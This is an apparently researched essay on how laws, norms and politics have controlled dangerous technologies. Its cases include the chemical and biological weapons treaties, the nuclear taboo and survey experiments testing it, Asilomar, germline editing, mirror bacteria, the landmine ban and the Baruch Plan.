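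Syria is the hardest case for the convention. It joined in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, that killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. Inspectors verified the destruction abroad of all the weapons that Syria initially declared, but the OPCW (2024) reported that they had doubted for 11 years that the declaration was complete. Meanwhile, Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria published its fifth report in January 2026. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

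Inspectors recorded 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and 19 of them were still open in March 2026. They also suspected about 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared. They could not settle the matter until rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Karabacak and Demir's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026) gives Syria's own count as 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

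Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Inspectors had asked the Syrian authorities to leave 75 suspicious cylinders in place at a base near Aleppo. When the inspectors arrived to examine them in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

The convention has also failed to prevent poisonings. Britain holds Russia responsible for using a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The nerve agent killed a woman named Dawn Sturgess. Another Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. He died in a Russian prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments announced that their analyses had found epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in a South American frog,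 in samples from his body. Russia denies responsibility for any of these poisonings.

Novichoks were on no schedule in 2018 (the parties added them the following year), and epibatidine was on none in 2024. The definition of chemical weapons by purpose covered both, so nobody could argue that they were legal. The OPCW has confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, on the battlefield in Ukraine but has not said who used it. Its standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. In November 2026 Britain endorsed a Ukrainian national report that blamed Russian forces, and called on other parties to support an independent OPCW investigation to identify those responsible.

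### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It prohibits developing, producing, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This definition also depends on purpose, so the two treaties' very different histories must have another cause.

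Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the biological treaty has 189 parties but no independent inspection body. The treaty also has no schedules of controlled agents. Members have made a political commitment to report on their laboratories each year, but many do not. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained there in 2022, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

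The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that hid a vastly expanded weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but no international body had the right to visit the city and check.

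The deception lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on mutual visits, but these stopped within a few years, before any outsiders had seen Russia's military biological laboratories.

The end of the Cold War also gave other states a chance to add inspections to the treaty. They spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have introduced mandatory declarations, visits to declared facilities, investigations of suspected breaches and an organisation to run them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose military and commercial secrets. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the rejection ended the talks.

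Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group could not agree on a final report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and scheduled three more sessions for 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This agreement is provisional, because states may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until they have accepted the whole document. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a further dispute over whether exporting countries should remain free to refuse sales of biological materials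 and equipment.

The group had one session left, on 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. The draft would establish two bodies, one to advise on science and one to support international cooperation, and leave verification to a further working group, so even complete success at that session would not create an inspectorate.

### Did inspection make the difference?

Whether the inspected chemical weapons treaty has worked better than the uninspected biological one depends on the measure. States destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons under the chemical treaty, while the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades under the biological one. But Syria and others have repeatedly used chemical weapons since the chemical treaty took effect in 1997, whereas no state is known to have used biological weapons in war since the biological treaty took effect in 1975.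 CBW Events argues that the biological treaty deserves part of the credit for this, despite its weak institutions.

The low military value of chemical weapons also helps explain why major powers were willing to give them up. Gas drifts with the wind, and well-equipped troops have masks and protective suits. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, long before any inspectorate existed. But the same law was part of a plan to replace the old weapons with new ones, and the United States abandoned the replacements only as it moved towards agreement with the Soviet Union and then towards the convention. Major powers also wanted assurance that their rivals would disarm. Low military value explains much less about Syria, where gas was useful against civilians and rebels without masks.

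The second explanation is technical. A chemical arsenal consists of tonnes of material in bunkers, so inspectors can weigh it and watch it burn. The same method would achieve much less for biological weapons, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a country that destroys its stock can regrow it within weeks from a small frozen sample.

Still, biological inspection can sometimes uncover a weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. A weapons programme also needs equipment that vaccine makers don't, such as chambers for testing how explosions spread germs. American and British visitors saw such chambers at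 Soviet institutes in 1991. But the inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers over a defeated country and still needed four years. A treaty inspectorate would have far less power.

The chemical and drug industries also had different interests. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricts trade with countries outside it. Drug companies, whose most valuable secrets may be a strain of bacteria or a production process, resisted intrusive visits under the biological protocol. This difference helps explain each treaty's form. The drug companies' resistance was probably not decisive in 2001, since the American government also wanted to protect its own biodefence laboratories.

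Inspection seems to have helped mainly by changing what other states knew. Russia and the United States could each see that the other was destroying its weapons. In Syria, inspectors didn't find the hidden bombs for more than a decade, but from 2014 onwards they documented gaps in the country's declaration. When the Soviet Union lied about Sverdlovsk, other governments had only their own intelligence and could not settle the argument. An inspectorate can make cheating harder to deny, but it could not make Assad disarm.

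### What law cannot do alone

Governments often pass laws only after the harm has occurred. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had already used the gas in Matsumoto the previous year, but Japan did not pass a law specifically against making sarin until April 1995. Defining banned substances by their purpose reduces this delay because legislators need not foresee each new substance, but it does not give inspectors the means to detect it. The OPCW's members agreed to strengthen its capacity for analysing biological toxins only in late 2026, after the epibatidine finding.

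International rules can take longer still. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. At least 50 countries wanted a timetable for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so one objector can block an agreement. It settled for two more years of discussion, as Times Leader's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador. The same forum did agree by consensus in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons. Supporters of a ban can also write a treaty outside the forum, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind the objectors.

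Like every treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention binds only the states that join it. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside it when the United States destroyed the last declared stocks, according to AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023). In 2017 two women killed the North Korean leader's half-brother with VX at Kuala Lumpur airport, a murder that the United States and others blamed on North Korea. Malaysia was a party to the convention, but this gave inspectors no right to enter North Korea.

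Enforcement also depends on governments being willing to act. WGCU reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned in November 2026 against "quoting laws to men with swords". The OPCW cannot open an investigation in Sudan on its own initiative, despite allegations of chemical attacks there. Syria signed the convention under threat of air strikes. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights under the convention in 2021, as UN News' *Syria* notes, but this removed only Assad's vote in the organisation, not his weapons. Syria opened its hidden sites only after rebels had overthrown the government that hid them.

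## Cultural controls: taboos, professional norms and public pressure

Revulsion at poison gas predates weapons inspections, and it restrains officials and chemists whom inspectors will never visit. Shared beliefs like this differ mainly in who enforces them.

A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the advantage. Leaders and the general public enforce it. It usually begins with a shocking event and grows stronger each time someone could break it and doesn't. A leader who breaks it risks outrage at home, the loss of allies and a bad conscience.

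A professional norm applies within a smaller group, such as geneticists, who form it through meetings, journals and open letters. Employees of AI companies have also signed such letters. Colleagues can refuse to hire, fund, publish or work with anyone who breaks the norm, which may end that person's career.

Movements begin with people who have no authority over the technology. They collect evidence of harm, bring victims before the public and embarrass governments and companies, which risk losing votes, customers or reputation if they resist.

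### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called the usual explanation, deterrence through fear that the victim or its allies would strike back, either wrong or incomplete. For several years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which could have retaliated with them. It accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

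Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues that a norm against nuclear use developed after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Public horror at the bombings and the anti-nuclear movement helped to create it, and it constrained officials even when they resented it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, discussed the taboo as an obstacle they wanted to remove. By the 1991 Gulf War, in her account, most senior American officials treated nuclear use as out of the question. She described the norm as applying mainly to the first use of nuclear weapons at a webinar summarised by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

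Other scholars accept the record of non-use but explain it differently. Tannenwald sets out two alternatives. Realists, who explain world politics by power, would say that any such tradition reflects the interests of the strongest nuclear states. Rationalists would say that a convention against using a weapon so destructive, with no defence against it, is obviously sensible and doesn't depend on moral feeling. The political scientist T. V. Paul writes of a "tradition" of non-use, which leaders maintain largely to protect their country's reputation.

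All these accounts predict that leaders will usually refrain from nuclear strikes, so it is hard to tell them apart from the historical record. But a growing advantage from a strike should change the minds of people who are calculating and not those of people under a taboo.

### Testing the taboo on the public

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested about 750 Americans' aversion to using nuclear weapons. Participants read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The president could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied only the conventional attack's chance of success. When it was 90 percent, the same as the nuclear attack's, about 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear attack. At 70 percent, about 39 percent did,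 and at 45 percent, slightly more than half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

A thousand deaths is a small number for a nuclear attack, and many people would make an exception for terrorists with a bomb. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino therefore wrote a harsher scenario, modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima, and put it to a representative American sample in July 2015 (Stanford University, 2017). An early summary by the two researchers, cited in Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, gave the sample as 620 people. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and kills 2,403 sailors, the Pearl Harbor death toll. Congress declares war and the ground campaign stalls. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or try to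 shock Iran into surrender by bombing a city.

In the survey reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, about 56 percent of Americans preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war. Washington Monthly reports that almost half of a separate group preferred the strike when the death toll was 2 million. About 59 percent of each group said they would approve if the president had ordered it, but approval is a weaker test of support for the strike because it includes people who would support a decision they would not have made. Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans had developed no taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing noncombatants.

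A third group considered a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 percent preferred the bombing to the ground war. Support for the nuclear strike was about 11 percentage points lower, even though it would kill the same number of civilians. This is a measurable aversion to nuclear weapons, but it is far too weak to be a taboo.

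Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran the newest version of the experiment, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, in fourteen surveys with 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. They varied the expected loss of American soldiers in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. One pair of surveys gave no number but mentioned political tension and public opposition to the war.

| Experiment | What a nuclear strike would achieve | Share preferring it |
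|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | 90% chance of success, the same as a conventional strike | about 19% |
| Press and colleagues | 90% chance, against 45% for a conventional strike | about 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Saves 20,000 troops, kills 100,000 civilians | about 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Saves 20,000 troops, kills 2 million civilians | about 48% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Ends the war (troop losses not mentioned), kills 100,000 civilians | 13.8% |
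| Slovic and colleagues | Saves 40,000 troops, kills 100,000 civilians | 50% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Saves 40,000 troops, kills 2 million civilians | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers, and that share changed little whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranians. Participants also seemed to value eliminating American losses. A strike that cut expected losses from 8,000 to none drew more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though both would save 8,000 lives.

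Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each person held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a strike. Differences in punitiveness explain most of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, which was wide overall but narrow among people with similar scores. Women supported the strikes more often than men at every stated level of troop losses.

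Support at 40,000 expected deaths was lower than Sagan and Valentino had found at 20,000, but this doesn't show that the taboo has strengthened. Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online, with nearly equal numbers from the two parties, instead of a representative sample. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a conference paper, examines change over time more directly by repeating experiments from before the 2022 invasion with 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India.

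Ordinary opinion polls give very different results. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. In *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, a study of Italians, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) argue that a general question draws out a considered opinion, while a war story draws out an emotional reaction. Both are real, but a government planning its arsenal in peacetime will mostly face considered opinion, while a president three months into a bloody war will probably face the emotional reaction.

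The answers also depend on what else people hear. Other researchers have reduced support for a strike by reminding participants of ethical and legal rules against killing civilians, or by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast. But in a real debate, someone would argue back. Sagan and Valentino tested competing arguments in 2025, and according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. The exception was a warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. This favours the rationalist account over Tannenwald's, at least for ordinary Americans.

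Foreign opinion may be a weaker restraint than officials once assumed. Schwartz (2024) quotes a 1950 American policy paper predicting that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war, but that many more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. His experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found that people supported a nuclear strike by an allied or partner country at least as much as one by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent supported the strike. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so participants had no retaliation to fear.

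A survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found Russians more reluctant to support the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 64 percent opposed even a demonstration explosion and 71 percent opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* describes a related experiment, which found that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable despite the war and the government's nuclear threats.

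### What the surveys can show about leaders

These survey results don't show what a president would do. Respondents are told that bombing will end the war, and they answer in a few minutes, with no generals or allies to question that assumption and no responsibility for the dead. A real leader would have to consider whether Iran would surrender at all, and what other nuclear powers would do next. Officials may also think differently from the public. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews previous studies and war games that found strong aversion among elites to using nuclear weapons, even where a strike had major military advantages.

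Surveys can show how much resistance a leader should expect from voters, and Smetana and colleagues tested whether knowing this would affect decisions about using nuclear weapons. They asked 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones to imagine being the national security adviser. In one scenario, after an explicit warning of nuclear retaliation, Iran kills about 4,700 of their country's troops in missile attacks that include nerve agents. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed it.

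Among the American officials, 34 percent were likely to recommend using nuclear weapons when the public was opposed and 57 percent when it was in favour. The share rose from 26 to 42 percent among British officials and from 19 to 35 percent among parliamentarians, although the increase among parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance. In scenarios where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion made less difference, and its effect was statistically significant only among British officials.

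The American officials came from an online survey panel, so few are likely to advise a president. Still, a third of them leaned towards nuclear use against the wishes of four-fifths of the public, so it is hard to call such use unthinkable. The influence of public opinion on a leader's decision therefore seems to vary, and in a costly war it could push towards use. The taboo that Tannenwald found in the archives restrained particular leaders, and it has always operated alongside nuclear treaties, safeguards and the fear of retaliation.

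### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of splicing until an international meeting could consider them. There is no known breach of this pause.

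The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. They replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. More dangerous experiments would need more secure laboratories and weaker hosts, such as bacteria crippled so that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments altogether. Many disliked restrictions, but according to accounts of the meeting, lawyers helped change their minds at an evening session by explaining that an infected technician could sue.

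The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after they were made. Researchers who broke them now risked losing their grants as well as their peers' approval. This happened to Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 inserted altered bone marrow cells into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division.

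Asilomar worked partly because the pause lasted only months and required little of the scientists. They also knew one another, and most of the Americans depended on the same funder. The scientists kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used the same techniques. Local residents had no say until 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause on some work at Harvard and MIT.

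The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without the feared accidents. The guidelines still apply to institutions that receive NIH funding for this research, and in 2025 the agency began a wider effort to modernise its biosafety rules.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to create a child this way until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad social agreement.

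He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing HIV to his children. A third edited child was born in 2019.

Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. Investigators found that his team had forged ethics documents. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Implanting an edited embryo was not a specific crime in China until 2021, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally.

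The norm was therefore far more effective as a basis for punishing the breach than for preventing it. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He Jiankui was planning. Some urged him to stop, but none spoke out publicly, and the profession had no clear channel for reporting him. He may also have misread the norm. Expert reports had begun to describe conditions under which heritable editing might be acceptable, and he claimed that his work met them.

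*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) examined 96 countries with relevant policies and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 96 expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to prevent the drug regulator from considering applications for trials. No trial can legally proceed while this restriction is in force, but Congress has to renew it each year.

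Privately funded companies are now testing the norm. In 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless research shows the method is safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar ambitions. In May 2025 three organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium.

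The moratorium's supporters argue that editing can damage DNA in unintended places, that the child cannot consent, and that parents can usually avoid a known disease by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. The companies reply that testing doesn't help couples who can produce no unaffected embryos, and that responsible, open research is better than more secret work like He's. Both sides accept that the technique is not ready, but in practice they differ on who decides when it is. A scientist who needs public grants and a university post has to care what colleagues think, whereas a company with private investors can hire people who already disagree with the norm and look for a country with looser laws.

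### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has built one, though chemists already make mirror proteins, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, was accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise and digest microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Most viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. If it could live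 on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread through the environment with few natural enemies. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support work towards one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

The group included people who had wanted to build mirror cells, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and gave it up. Their involvement made the warning more credible. The timing was also good, because no company sells a mirror organism and few careers depend on making one, so the entrenchment that Collingridge feared has barely begun. The scientists could also foresee the danger from basic biology, without waiting for an accident.

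There is more disagreement about the steps toward a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, a working mirror-image copy of the machinery cells use to make proteins, could produce useful drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Some chemists who study mirror molecules think the risk is speculative and fear that restrictions will spread to harmless work. Supporters of a ban answer that prohibiting only the finished organism would come too late, because by then many laboratories could take the last step.

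Scientists debated which research on mirror cells to restrict at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating them. There was still no dedicated international law, and restraint depended mainly on researchers and funders. Nobody has yet had a strong reason to defy the norm, so the wide agreement is weak evidence that it would restrain a laboratory that did.

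### Landmines under military threat

Armies lay anti-personnel mines to slow an enemy's soldiers, but civilians, including children, can also set them off, even decades later. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Surgeons and mine clearers supplied evidence from countries such as Cambodia and Angola, and survivors spoke to diplomats and journalists. The campaign also put pressure on suppliers. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies linked to making mine components, 17 of which promised to stop.

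The campaigners also had to answer military objections. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, written with military officers, which concluded that the mines had rarely made a decisive difference. This conclusion made the ban easier for governments to accept, but it also meant that part of the campaign's support depended on a judgement about warfare that could change.

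When talks at the UN failed to produce a ban, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, two months after the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but not of anti-vehicle mines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the stigma against anti-personnel mines spread beyond the treaty's members, and legal international trade in them almost stopped.

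Russia laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and in April Finland announced that it planned to leave too. Lithuania's parliament voted for withdrawal by 107 to 0 and Finland's by 157 to 18. All five withdrawals took effect between late December 2025 and February 2026, after which the treaty had about 160 members. Poland said in December 2025 that it would start making anti-personnel mines again.

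The five governments argued that they needed every available way to slow a Russian invasion and could not accept limits that Russia did not. Critics replied that the countries could already lay anti-vehicle mines, and that their own farmers and children would live with the new ones. Both arguments were old, but an invasion now seemed more likely, and the movement had little power to punish politicians whose voters feared Russia more than they disliked mines. The norm's weakness in these countries resembles the result of the Iran experiments, in which support for a forbidden weapon rose with the number of soldiers it seemed likely to save.

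The norm against mines partly survived. The governments that left the treaty did so openly, followed its procedure and promised to use mines responsibly, which they would have had little reason to do if the stigma had disappeared. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed and warned that the withdrawals would weaken a stigma it considered worth keeping. But Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300, so Norway gave up less by staying than Finland would have.

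Ukraine's president signed a decree in June 2025 to leave the treaty, but the treaty does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. The government then declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

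## Political controls: who can decide, and who can make others comply

Lithuania's parliament acted legally when it gave up the country's ban on anti-personnel mines. A legal control lasts only while the people with the power to end it want to keep it, so it needs political support long after the law has passed.

Part of that work is giving the government competent staff. The new American policy on DNA orders depends on NIST scientists whom Congress might not fund. A control also needs a coalition that outlasts one election. The 2024 DNA framework lacked one and did not survive a change of president. People who lose by a control will resist it unless somebody compensates them. During the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, richer countries did this by paying into a fund for poorer ones. Governments also need leverage over those who still refuse, such as sanctions or a promise to protect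 an ally that forgoes nuclear weapons. Technologies change, and people tend to ignore or scrap the rules if there is no accepted way to revise them.

### A plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, proposed that a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, do all the dangerous atomic work. It rejected both a simple promise not to use atomic bombs and a system that left the dangerous work to national governments under international inspection.

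The Authority would have controlled every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would have run the mines, the refineries and the plants that make bomb material, including the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority could have studied atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made some harmless activity dangerous. States and companies could have operated research reactors, and later power stations, with a licence and leased fuel.

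The consultants expected to "denature" this fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. This is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The boundary between safe and dangerous work was therefore weaker than the plan assumed.

Ownership's main advantage was that it made cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have had to work out whether a state's uranium mine was for peaceful purposes, because only the Authority could mine uranium and any other mine would have been a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* thus avoided the problem of proving intent, which arose later under the chemical and biological weapons treaties because they define weapons by their purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. A government that seized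 those on its own soil would have alerted the others, which could then have taken over the plants on theirs.

### Who would give up what first

The United States would have surrendered its monopoly in stages over several years. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, but the consultants left most of the remaining timetable to negotiators because they thought the order of the steps would affect whether countries accepted the plan, not whether it worked. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed during the transition, their country would still have its plants and be well placed to make bombs, which a Soviet official could read as a reason to refuse.

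President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and that he made the plan harsher. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and asked the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over such punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working.

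Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, thought Baruch's timetable asked too much of the Soviet Union. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium reserves. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources as an early step, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the survey having lost very little. Gromyko's timetable was just as one-sided, since it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before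 anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the formal veto, which mattered less than the means of enforcement. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction was war, and a Security Council veto could not stop other countries from declaring one. The UN had no army of its own. Under its charter, members were to place forces at the Security Council's disposal by special agreement, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that no such agreement has ever been concluded.

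On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote was not decisive, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. A US government history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

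Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a stronger rival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Soviet records suggest that Moscow was no more committed. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. He approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, but only after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

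*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that rivals will never see such a proposal as fair. This explains the Soviet objection well, but if Gromyko was right about Stalin, a fairer timetable would probably have failed too.

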